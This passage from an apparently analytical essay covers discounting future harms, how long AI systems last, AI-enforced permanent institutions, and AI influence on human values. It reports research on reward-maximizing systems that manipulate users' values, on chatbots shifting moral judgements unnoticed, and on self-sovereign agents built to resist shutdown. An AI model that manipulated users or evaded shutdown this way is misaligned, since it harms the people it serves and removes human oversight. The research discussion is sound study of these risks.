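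Agencies can still use the 2% rate when comparing leasing with buying or finding the cheapest way to reach a goal they have already chosen. For these analyses, OMB (2026) sets inflation-adjusted rates from 1.1% for three-year projects to 2.0% for those lasting twenty years or more. An agency choosing between two equally safe dam controls could therefore discount their costs at 2%, but one deciding whether to require safe controls at all would use 3% and 7%.

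In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* of February 2026 keeps the 3.5% discount rate for short-term proposals. The rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that, and since 2018 the Treasury has ended its calculations at 125 years. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, two of Drupp's co-authors, wrote the technical annexes to the UK review, dated 30 June (Freeman and Groom 2026). *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, from the British research centre CETEx, recommends that the Treasury continue to base the rate on time preference and not return to private returns, which it used until 2003. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026) includes the ministry's reply, and an analyst should check it for any change before using the February rates.

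### Fifty years of smaller floods

Suppose extra design work at the dam now would save $5 million a year in flood damage from year eleven to year sixty. The savings start only after the team has left, and they add up to $250 million. The next table shows their value today, with all figures adjusted for inflation.

| Discount rate | Value today | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $35 million | Private returns; the higher US rate for regulations |
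| 3.5%, then 3% after year 30 | $85 million | UK guidance of February 2026 |
| 3% | $96 million | The lower US rate for regulations |
| 2% | $129 million | The experts' median |
| 0.1% | $241 million | A small yearly chance of extinction, and nothing else |
| 0% | $250 million | No discounting |

If the work costs $60 million, it is worth doing at every discount rate in the table except 7%. At that rate, the last thirty years of savings make up less than a quarter of the present value, though they are three-fifths of the total before discounting.

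The figures also assume that the software stays in use for all sixty years. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the owner replaces it with a system that would have prevented the damage anyway. At a 3% discount rate, the work is then worth about $55 million instead of $96 million, so it no longer covers its cost. This chance of replacement weakens the case more than raising the discount rate from 2% to 3% does, and it is unrelated to how much later people matter.

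Whoever chooses the discount rate can often determine the result. Al Yaqoobi and Ausloos describe this problem in British contracts under which private companies finance public buildings and the government pays them back over decades. A high rate makes the later payments count for less, which can make private finance look cheaper than paying for the building at the start. A developer who wanted to skip the design work could correctly call 7% standard practice, but should at least have to also show the result at 2%.

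### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

In 1998 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that someone who is unsure of the right discount rate should use a lower one for more distant effects. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, and never changes. Weitzman averaged what a future dollar would be worth today at each rate, rather than averaging the rates themselves to get 4%.

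A dollar due in ten years is worth 91 cents today at 1% and 51 cents at 7%. The average is 71 cents, equivalent to a steady rate of about 3.5%. A dollar due in a hundred years is worth 37 cents at 1% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average is a little under 19 cents, equivalent to a steady rate of only 1.7%. By then, the 7% case contributes almost nothing, so the answer depends on the 1% case and how likely it is. For $1 million of damage in a century, Weitzman's method gives a present value of about $185,000, while a flat 4% rate gives less than $20,000.

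The argument depends on the rate staying where it starts. If the rate were instead set anew each year, with equal chances of 1% and 7%, the high and low years would largely even out, and a constant rate of about 3.9% would be right however distant the harm.

The French economist Christian Gollier found a more awkward problem. A dollar invested for a hundred years grows to $2.70 at 1% and to $868 at 7%. The average, $435, is what a steady 6.3% would produce, so the same uncertainty now seems to call for a rate that rises over time. In 2010 Gollier and Weitzman agreed on an answer. The $868 would arrive in a world where people are probably rich already, so each dollar of it does less good. With that adjustment, the long-run rate does fall towards its lowest possible value. This matters for the patient donors of the previous section, because much of a fund's average growth comes from futures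 in which people need the money least.

Declining rates also have a practical weakness, because they can lead later analysts to reverse today's decisions. Under the UK schedule, an analyst today discounts years 31 to 60 at 3% a year. An analyst who repeats the exercise in year 30 will treat those years as the near future and use 3.5%. She might then cancel inspections that today's plan depends on, even if nothing about the dam had changed. A fund whose terms fix the inspections in advance would guard against this, but it would be less flexible.

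### If AI makes everyone rich

The Ramsey rule was designed for economies that grow by a few per cent a year. With pure time preference of 1%, responsiveness of 1.5 and growth of 3%, it gives a discount rate of 5.5%. With growth of 30%, as in Growiec and Prettner's earlier AI takeover scenario, it gives 46%. The formula is only approximate at such high rates, and exact compounding gives nearly 50%. At either rate, $1 million of damage in year fifty is worth less than one cent today.

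This is less absurd than it sounds when the harm is financial. After fifty years of 30% growth, people would be roughly half a million times as rich as they are now. They could rebuild a flooded warehouse without noticing the cost, so it would be odd for today's much poorer residents to make sacrifices to spare them the expense.

Lives are different, because people will pay more to protect their lives as they get richer. A billionaire gets very little from an extra dollar but has as much reason to avoid drowning as anyone else, so she will pay far more to stay safe. If being alive remains about as good as it is today, then with responsiveness of 1.5 and growth of 30%, the value of a statistical life would rise by about 45% a year. That cancels all but the 1% for impatience in the 46% discount. A death in year fifty would count for about 61% as much as a death today, or in full for someone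 who rejects discounting for impatience.

The value of life may not rise that quickly. The US Department of Transportation assumes that it grows in proportion to income, which here would mean 30% a year. The remaining discount would be about 16% a year, and a death in year fifty would count for less than a thousandth of one today. The weight given to distant deaths therefore depends on how people would value safety at incomes nobody has ever had. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) collects some evidence from ordinary economic growth. As rich countries have grown richer, they have devoted a rising share of their spending and research to health, and the cost of complying with US safety and environmental rules has climbed sharply since 1970. This fits economic models in which wealthy societies shift from growth towards safety, though Clancy notes that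 the evidence is only correlational.

The issue affects ordinary projects too. If the $5 million a year at the dam represented half an expected death at $10 million a life, and the value of a life grew by 2% a year with incomes, the design work would be worth $179 million at a 3% discount rate, not $96 million. UK guidance has reflected this for years. The 2022 edition of the Green Book used a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3.5% for risks to life and health, leaving out the part that reflects growing wealth.

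The harm may also come in futures where the economy doesn't grow. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 30% growth for fifty years and a 10% chance of none. The discount rate would be 46% in the first case and 1% in the second. By Weitzman's method, a dollar in year fifty is worth about 6 cents today, the same as at a steady discount rate of 5.8%. The 10% chance of no growth therefore removes most of the effect of explosive growth on the discount rate.

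Even this assumes the flood is equally likely in both futures. A poor owner is more likely to have dismissed the dam's engineers and let the software decay, so much of the damage might fall on people no richer than we are. Safeguards against the flood work like insurance, which is worth more than its average payout because it pays when people need the money. The UK review has prompted discussion of this idea for public investment in general. *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), from the IFoA, a professional body for actuaries, singles out "social insurance" as one of the review's significant subjects. Averages can mislead in the fast-growth future too, since the economy could grow by 30% a year without people in the valley getting much of the money.

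Clancy discounts the future for another reason. He sees few ethical grounds for giving later people less weight, but thinks there is some chance each year that AI, war or another upheaval will make past trends useless as a guide. His basic model assumes that a policy has no effect on welfare after that point, so the yearly chance of an upheaval acts as a discount rate. This simplification is reasonable for grants to ordinary science but works badly for long-lived AI systems, because an upheaval doesn't erase copies of a published model, and an AI-enforced constitution might matter most afterwards. Clancy drops the assumption when he considers whether science could cause human extinction.

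### The Paradox of Doom

Nearly everyone accepts the chance of extinction as a reason to discount distant harms. Growiec and Prettner argue that this discounting has a perverse effect, because the more likely people think extinction is, the less they will want to invest in preventing it.

The model gives each person a fixed yearly chance of dying and humanity a fixed yearly chance of extinction. Someone who cares only about herself discounts the future by the sum of the two, because either would stop her from enjoying her savings. If the chance of death is 1% and the chance of extinction is 0.1%, her discount rate is about 1.1%. Someone who cares equally about all her descendants can ignore her own death if the family stays the same size, because a child will enjoy the savings instead. Her discount rate is still 0.1%, however much she cares about her descendants, because extinction would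 kill them too.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a gene, which a child has only about a 50% chance of inheriting. Births then offset only part of the loss from deaths, so the discount rate again includes some individual mortality. In every version, an extra percentage point of extinction risk adds about a percentage point to the discount rate. The model leaves out all other reasons for discounting, and its rate depends on perceived risk, which may be far from the true risk.

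If the team discounts only for extinction, the dam's design work is worth $241 million when the yearly extinction risk is 0.1%. At 1%, it is worth about $177 million, because humanity is less likely to be around for the later savings.

It is much less clear that the effect weakens the case for preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner make an exception for any measure that people believe will lower the risk, since accepting the measure also lowers the discount rate. They present this as the only exception, but it covers most of what AI safety spending is meant to do. Suppose people discount by 2% a year for other reasons. Permanently removing a 1% yearly risk of extinction is then worth about 17 years of humanity's present well-being, while removing a 0.1% risk is worth a little over two, so people have more reason to act against the larger risk. In Jones's model, optimal spending is also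 higher when the risk is higher.

The paradox is stronger when a measure is slow or addresses only part of the danger. If a defence takes thirty years to build and the risk is 2% a year until then, there is a 45% chance it will come too late. Given the same 2% discount for other reasons, removing a 0.1% risk from AI is worth less than half as much if pandemics and wars still pose a 1% risk every year. These results favour quick measures and action against several dangers at once.

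Growiec and Prettner suggest that their mechanism helps explain why governments neglect catastrophic risks. It can't explain much of the low spending on asteroids that Chevalier found, because such a small risk barely changes anyone's discount rate. The model shows how a perfectly rational person might respond to a fixed danger, but nobody has yet tested whether real people become less willing to pay for prevention when they hear that extinction is likely. Either way, Growiec and Prettner make a sound practical suggestion that people seeking money for safety work should present evidence that it reduces the risk, since alarm alone may not help.

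### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Whether to discount for impatience is a moral question. Drupp's survey shows what economists think about it, but their opinions don't settle what we owe to someone born in 2080. It is also a moral question whether the owner may leave people at risk of drowning because the valley will be richer overall.

How much the value of money depends on wealth is partly a factual question. Researchers can estimate how quickly extra money loses value to one person as she gets richer by observing how she saves and which risks she takes. But they can't determine from her choices how much a dollar to a rich person should count against a dollar to a poor one.

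Future growth is a matter of fact, but we may learn the answer too late to use it. Interest rates offer some early evidence, because people who expected to be hundreds of times richer would want to borrow against that wealth, which would drive rates up. OMB's forecast for 2026 puts the thirty-year rate at 2% after inflation, which suggests that investors don't expect 30% growth, though they can be wrong about something without precedent. Economists could improve estimates of the value of life by comparing how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs as their countries get richer. The estimates would be better at ordinary incomes, but only weak evidence of how people would behave in an economy half a million times larger per person.

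The risk of extinction will be the hardest to estimate. Clancy used forecasts from a 2022 tournament to estimate the yearly risk from new biological technology. The figures he derived from specialists were about 140 times those he derived from generalist forecasters with good records. The tournament's questions about 2024 and 2030 will show which group judges the near future better, but neither group can build a record of predicting extinctions.

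The chance that someone replaces the dam software is much easier to estimate, because owners of dams, railways and aircraft have records of when they retired old systems.

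## How long AI systems and their effects last

At the dam, even a small chance each year that the owner would replace the software greatly reduced the value of the team's design work. The safety effort a system deserves therefore depends heavily on how long it lasts. A model, the system around it and their effects can end at very different times, so we have to distinguish them.

A model lasts as long as someone has its weights and a machine that can run them. A deployed system lasts as long as people keep using it, and its owner may replace its model several times. The system's effects last as long as the world is different because of it. At a dam, for example, engineers might replace the forecasting model every three years and the gate software after forty, while the town that grew up below the dam because the floods stopped might stand for centuries.

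### Survival arithmetic

If owners replace 10% of the remaining original systems each year, 90% are left after one year, 81% after two and about 0.5% after fifty. If they replace 1% a year, about 60% are left after fifty years.

| Yearly chance of replacement | Left after 10 years | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% | 10 years |
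| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 20 years |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 1,000 years |

The fault in the dam software causes 0.2 expected deaths a year for as long as it remains. Over sixty years, that comes to about 2 deaths if the owner has a 10% chance each year of replacing the software with a sound version, and about 9 if the chance is 1%. At $10 million a life, removing the fault is worth about $20 million in the first case and $90 million in the second.

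Systems that have already lasted a long time may be more likely to last longer. Suppose a government installs 1,000 systems. Half are easy to replace, with a 10% chance of replacement each year, and half are hard to replace, with a 1% chance. In the first year, 5.5% of the systems would be replaced. After fifty years about 305 would remain, compared with 59 if the first year's rate had continued. Nearly all the survivors would be hard to replace, so only about 1% of them would be replaced the following year. The rate falls because the easily replaced systems go first, even though no individual system becomes harder to replace. Weitzman's falling discount rates follow from the same arithmetic.

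If the dam team thinks the two rates are equally likely for its own software, it should average the expected deaths under each rate, which gives 5.5 deaths. Using the average rate of 5.5% gives only 3.5 deaths, because it understates the chance that the software lasts a long time.

A system can become harder to replace as it ages, because other software comes to depend on it and the people who understood it retire. Age can also make replacement more likely, when spare parts run out or the last supplier closes. Records of how long systems have lasted could show which effect is stronger.

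### Models that lead for weeks

The companies that build the most capable AI models replace them quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers that July. Anthropic released four versions of its Opus model between 24 November 2025 and 28 May 2026, according to a table of release dates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that a model typically stays on top for about seven weeks.

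A model may stay in use after better ones are released, because a company that has built and tested a product on it may be in no hurry to change. Even if the developer withdraws the model, others may have the same abilities. According to Epoch AI, the best models with published weights have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. So if a developer retires a closed model after a year, anyone may already be able to download an equally capable one and keep it indefinitely.

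Safety work that fits only one version of a model may be useful for just a few months, while a test that developers can run on every new version stays useful for longer.

### Programs from the 1960s

Some of the best evidence that computer systems can last for decades comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025) identifies the 11 federal systems most in need of replacement, out of 69 that agencies had put forward. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run.

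| What the system supports | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | 60 years | 2 years |
| Tax processing | 59 years | 1 year |
| Clinical and patient administration | 55 years | 1 year |
| Radiation monitoring | 51 years | 16 years |
| Certain dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years |

The first three run on nearly new machines, so worn-out hardware hasn't limited the life of the software. Vendors no longer support any part of the Department of the Interior's system for dams and power plants. In 2019, GAO had already listed it among the ten most critical cases. The department now plans to finish replacing it in August 2027.

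The auditors' follow-up allows a rough check on the survival table. In 2019, agencies named the 65 systems that most needed modernising. By February 2025 they had finished modernising 28, or a little over 9% of the remaining systems each year. At that rate, fewer than 1% would be left after fifty years. But the agencies had chosen these systems as urgent, so the rate for old systems in general could well be lower. They had finished only three of the ten most critical systems, or about 6% a year.

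Replacing an old system is risky, which helps explain why agencies delay it. The Department of Veterans Affairs has been trying to replace its health records system since 2001. It abandoned three attempts, and during the fourth it paused installation for most of a year because staff and patients were unhappy with the new system. At the Federal Aviation Administration, projects to replace air traffic control systems take more than twelve years on average after the agency settles the plan. Treasury inspectors found that the Internal Revenue Service had no specific or long-term plans for 191 of the 231 old systems it had identified.

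Private companies keep old software too. Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that up to 70% of the software used by the 500 largest US companies is at least twenty years old. The research firm IDC expects financial institutions to spend $57 billion maintaining old payment systems in 2028. As the headline suggests, companies now use AI to speed up replacement, so records from the past few decades may overstate how long today's software will last.

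None of this old software is AI in the modern sense, and a trained forecasting model may go out of date faster than a program that calculates taxes. But the dam team is building a system that has to fit into the same kind of equipment, and it would be unwise to assume the owner will replace it on schedule.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often wrote years with two digits to save computer memory, so 1975 became 75. Few expected their programs to still be running in 2000, when a computer might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or reject a payment. Many of the programs were still in use as 2000 approached. Newer programs often had the same fault because they had to exchange records with the old ones.

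The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Year 2000 computer repairs would cost the country about $100 billion. Worldwide estimates at the time ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Nobody audited the total, and some of the money paid for new equipment that companies would have bought anyway.

The episode gives some support to those who would leave the work to people who come later. Memory was very expensive in 1965, and a dollar saved then and invested at 5% would have grown to about $5.50 by 2000. Later programmers also finished most of the repairs in time. But they knew exactly when the danger would arrive and could still change the programs. The dam team can't count on either advantage for a fault that appears only at an unusual river level.

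Even some repairs for the Year 2000 problem stayed in use longer than their makers planned. A common shortcut was to read the two-digit years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. It was cheap and gave owners twenty years to install something better. Some never did, and their systems failed in January 2020.

### Old weights and abandoned devices

Published models can remain popular long after better ones appear. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, was still among the most downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face in 2025. It is small, cheap to run, and good enough for simple jobs such as sorting text. But download counts are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may download the same files repeatedly, while a copy that someone downloads once and uses every day counts only once.

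Abandoned devices are more worrying because they may keep working after everyone responsible for them has lost interest. Morabito and Tatipamula recall the Mirai malware, which took over insecure internet-connected cameras and video recorders and used them to attack other computers. The owners may not have noticed anything wrong. An AI system that controls a machine could do more damage than a camera if a stranger took it over.

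Their main worry, though, is about communication standards, which can outlast every individual device. Once millions of machines rely on the same way of identifying themselves and exchanging messages, changing it becomes nearly impossible, even when its flaws are obvious. The internet still relies on design decisions from the 1980s. Morabito and Tatipamula fear that companies will lock in the rules for how AI-controlled machines communicate before anyone understands the consequences, which they call "agentic ossification". If they are right, work on shared standards must be done early, even if each machine that follows the standards lasts only ten years.

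### Agents that might pay for themselves

Cameras and old tax programs keep running because someone still supplies the electricity. An AI agent that could pay its own bills wouldn't need even that much human involvement. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, define such an agent by four properties:

- Operational independence: it carries out tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
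- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough money and computing power to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: no single company or authority could easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its behaviour or tools when conditions change.

Many agents have the first property for limited tasks. Most still depend on a person or company for accounts and computing, and can be stopped if the provider withdraws them. Spore.fun's agents have made some progress towards the second property.

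Qu and colleagues call fully self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility, though much of their evidence suggests such agents were still far off. In a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, even leading agents successfully completed only about 2.5% of the projects. Agents have improved quickly since then, so this figure is probably out of date. Qu and colleagues also found no thorough test that measures an agent's income together with its running costs, which would be needed to tell whether it could support itself. They add that small errors build up over long tasks and that agents that modify themselves often get worse at things they could do before.

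An agent with all four properties therefore remains speculative, as does any estimate of its lifespan. If each agent had a 5% chance every month of running out of money, about 54% would remain after a year and fewer than 5% after five years. As with government software, the survivors would tend to be those with better prospects. Stopping them could require many organisations to cooperate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents working across public networks may have no central authority over them.

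### The argument for permanent institutions

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build an AI-run institution that pursued almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an institution with a constant risk of collapse would need to keep that risk below about 1 in 1.4 million a year, far lower than any human institution has achieved.

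First, the institution has to preserve its goals. Written laws leave gaps that later judges fill in their own way, but an institution could store an entire AI that understood what the founders wanted. Digital copies of that AI need not decay. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of an error at a particular point, the chance that at least two are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, the chance that most are wrong is about 0.001%. These figures hold only if errors are independent, which is one reason to keep the copies in different places.

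The institution then has to carry out the goals, using AI systems that share them and keep them as they learn. Finally, it has to prevent disruption. For this step, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic power. It could watch for rebellion, and it could survive disasters that would kill people, because AI systems don't catch diseases or need crops.

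They are confident in the first and last steps and less sure of the middle one. Their best guess is that a society could probably remain stable for a trillion years unless it met aliens, and they put the probability that this is feasible at at least 20%.

William MacAskill adds other mechanisms in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Leaders might live indefinitely. They might design the preferences of the next generation, most of whom could be AI systems, so that nobody wanted to rebel. People might alter their own minds to make a belief unshakeable. Once society had invented everything it could, no new technology would upset the balance of power.

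MacAskill is replying to the worry behind Tarsney's model, that later events will erase the effects of everything we do except preventing extinction. Like Tarsney, he points out that another species might take our place if humans died out. He thinks this is more likely than not, and he gives about even odds that aliens would otherwise settle our part of space. If these successors did as well as we would have, preventing human extinction would be worth roughly 75% less than it first appears.

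### Would the goals survive learning?

Digital copying preserves an AI's weights exactly, but an AI that governs a changing world has to learn about it. People's values seem to be spread across their habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, so that learning something new can change what they care about. If AI systems work similarly, years of experience could slowly alter their goals. Reloading the original AI could help with this problem too, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having the original judge difficult cases itself.

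Suppose the constitution gives every adult one vote. The original AI might know exactly what its makers meant by this in 2040. In 2400 it might have to decide whether a digital person who has made a thousand copies of herself gets one vote or a thousand. It would have learned nothing in the meantime that could corrupt it, but somebody would have to tell it about 360 years of history, and what they chose to include could determine its decision.

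Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose briefing several copies of an AI model in different ways and letting them compare their conclusions. This should catch a biased summary. It would help much less against a mistake in the original model, because every copy would share it, however many there were.

As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider troublesome questions, or halt philosophy and technology altogether. That might well keep its goals unchanged on Earth for millions of years, but it would do enormous harm to the people living under it. It would also confine the institution to Earth, where complex life will probably die out within one to two billion years.

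Nobody can yet observe how an AI's goals change over decades of learning, partly because today's systems learn little after training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. So far, the test has shown little evidence that they improve with experience.

### Several institutions instead of one

A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of MacAskill's paper asks what would happen if several lasting institutions held conflicting values. Natural selection might then favour whichever institutions competed best, and the founders' wishes would matter less over time.

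This objection affects more than the last step, because without a dominant power, preventing drift and preventing disruption both become harder. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that the institution needs to solve only a fairly simple version of the problem of giving AI the right goals. It can check its systems with slow and expensive methods because it can stop everyone else from using less careful ones. With three rival institutions, each would be tempted to drop any check that slowed it down, and none could safely stop developing its own technology.

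MacAskill replies that lasting rivals could still reach a stable balance if defence became much easier than attack, for example between settled star systems. Countries might also sign treaties and build AI systems to enforce them. But he notes that past advantages for defenders, such as those from castles and trenches, were temporary. An AI-enforced treaty would require each side to verify the actual goals of the other's AI systems, which nobody can yet do reliably.

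Even a dominant institution would need a way to control everyone else. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider assigning an AI to watch each person, and note that renting enough computing power for a roughly human-level watcher cost about $10 an hour in 2022. For eight billion people, that comes to about $700 trillion a year, around six times the world's economic output. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At that rate, the annual cost after one more decade would be between about 2% and 100% of today's output. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, since its main purpose would be to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for space.

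Removing one cause of instability may also add less stability than it seems to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Leaders who didn't age would still face coups, wars and their own mistakes, so MacAskill's mechanisms have to work together.

### From possible to likely

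*AGI and Lock-in* is mostly about what people could build, and much less about whether they would. MacAskill goes further and expects about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future will be to disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. He thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years. These are his judgements, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

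One reason he gives is that a government wouldn't have to make itself permanent all at once. It might secure its power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It would take 17 stages to pass a million years. If each stage had a 90% chance of success, the government would have about a 17% chance of getting that far. If each had a 99% chance, it would have about an 84% chance.

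However, any constant chance of failure per stage would eventually bring the government down. For the government to last forever, that chance has to keep shrinking. If it began at 10% and halved with each stage, the government would have about an 81% chance of never falling. The argument therefore depends on whether holding power makes it steadily easier to hold. That is plausible for a government that controls all the AI systems in its army, and less so for one that has to rely on soldiers and voters. If power does become easier to hold, prevention would probably work best early, because the first ten-year stage would be far easier to interrupt than the fifth.

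Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue more generally that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance within a thousand years is about 63%. But this assumes that permanent states are possible, which is the point in dispute. A state that lasted ten thousand years and then collapsed would affect a great many people without determining what happens afterwards.

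JS Denain and Anson Ho, researchers at Epoch AI, argue that people making predictions about AI and the far future often infer astonishing technologies from the assumption that AI will become very capable, without asking how hard those technologies are to build. This criticism applies to some of MacAskill's mechanisms, such as settling other stars soon after an intelligence explosion. It has less force against an AI-enforced constitution in a single country, which might need little more than reliable AI and a government willing to use it. Such a constitution could do terrible harm within two hundred years, so the case for guarding against it doesn't depend on its lasting a million.

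### What records could settle

For ordinary systems, we mostly need better records. GAO reports that nobody knows how much old technology the federal government uses, because the White House budget office doesn't require agencies to identify it. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in April 2026 would require federal agencies to list every old system they use, according to the technology company CGI (2026).

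An inventory of this kind would be a good start, but a list of systems still in use omits those already retired, so it makes long lives look more common than they are. Researchers would need to follow a group of systems from installation and record when and why owners replaced each one. Following 100 systems for five years could be enough to tell a high replacement rate from a low one, since owners would replace about 41 of them at a yearly rate of 10% and only about 5 at 1%. Model developers could publish retirement dates and how many customers still used each model at the end. Device makers could count the products that keep connecting after support ends. Published weights would be harder to track, because people can run copies on their own computers without telling anyone.

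The same method can't settle the question for permanent institutions, because nobody has built one. If a hundred of them existed and all survived for a century, statisticians could be fairly confident that the yearly chance of collapse was below about 3 in 10,000, but that would still be consistent with an average life of little more than 3,000 years. Showing that the chance was below one in a million would take about three million years of combined experience without a failure. Researchers can test parts of the argument much sooner, for example by letting copies of an AI learn in different simulated worlds and checking whether they still agree with the original, though they could only test for changes in the AI's goals that they had thought to look for.

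## Building for people whose values are unknown

An AI system could keep its goals unchanged for a century and still serve people badly, because the people alive by then might want something else. The dam team can be fairly sure that residents in year fifty will want to be safe from flooding, but it has to design the software without knowing most of what else they will want.

### Needs that almost everyone shares

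Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill extends the idea to whole societies. He suggests that scientific knowledge, material wealth, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe would help a society whatever future its members hoped for.

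Whatever their values, later people won't want an AI system to kill them, and they will want to be able to understand it and stop it. If the system runs a dam, a resident who wants to restore the river and one who wants more electricity both need to know why it opens the gates and have a way to close them.

Other values are contested. The dam software could use residents' phone locations to check that the floodplain was empty before releasing water, which some would welcome and others would call spying. In a bad flood, it might have to send the water towards either sixty houses or the forty that flooded last time. Residents may disagree about how much electricity to give up for the fish. Some might object to switching the software off if they came to believe it had feelings.

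People who share a need may still disagree about how much protection is enough. For example, people who all want to avoid drowning may disagree about how much to spend on lowering the risk.

### Fixing today's values

The simplest design builds in present values and makes them hard to change. This works best for shared needs. If a dam's software can never release water faster than a town's flood walls can handle, fifty years of lobbying by a power company can't gradually loosen the limit.

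Fixing a system's values in advance works much worse when those values are contested. MacAskill observes that every generation has had people who were sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and whose mistakes were obvious to their descendants. A machine built in 1800 to enforce the property laws of the American South would have sent people who had escaped slavery back to their owners for as long as it ran.

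*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem for one person. Developers usually train an AI system to earn the highest score on a single, unchanging reward function, which is a rule that scores outcomes by how much someone wants them. If a therapy chatbot learns what its user Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought, it will encourage those habits, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot.

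An AI system that serves only a person's original wishes can still change that person. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. An AI assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

### Following values as they change

The opposite design keeps learning what people want and adjusts to it. If the valley's residents slowly came to care more about fish than electricity, the software would shift the river's flow to match, and nobody would have to revisit the decision every few years. But such a system may influence the values it is following.

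Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores each further one at +100. Leaving him alone scores zero, while showing him three conspiracy theories totals +100. A system that tries to maximize this total will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Similarly, a dam system scored on residents' satisfaction could reduce the flooding or persuade them that a little flooding is normal.

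Making the system less farsighted removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait brings an immediate reward, but a system has to look further ahead to detect that it reduces users' trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for, including what the person wants at each moment, what they want at the end, and what they would have wanted without the AI. Every definition either encouraged influence that people might object to or made the system too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious definition allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. In Bob's case, the system could do nothing. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

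### Do chatbots change people's values?

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI systems have this kind of influence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. Each person then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and others with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

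When the first chatbot argued for stricter judgements, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the acts people had discussed with the neutral chatbot barely moved. Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

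The sample was small and young. The design also has a weakness, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where unusually high or low answers tend to drift anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out this drift as the explanation. The neutral condition does little to rule it out, because its ratings averaged about 5.4 from the start, and an average near the middle would stay the same even if individual answers drifted.

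The other experiment studied ordinary advice instead of persuasion. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults advise people who faced real dilemmas. Some first discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any value. Participants who talked with a chatbot still gave more weight to personal interests, especially success and status, than those who read the text. The difference had almost vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI.

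These results suggest that ordinary conversations shift people's priorities only briefly, while the effects of deliberate persuasion may last for weeks. Neither experiment tested anything close to decades of daily use. Still, the results give the dam team a reason not to let the software survey residents about their values right after advising them. An independent survey some weeks later would avoid the brief effect, but if the system had been trying to persuade residents, that effect might remain.

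### When the system learns from people it has influenced

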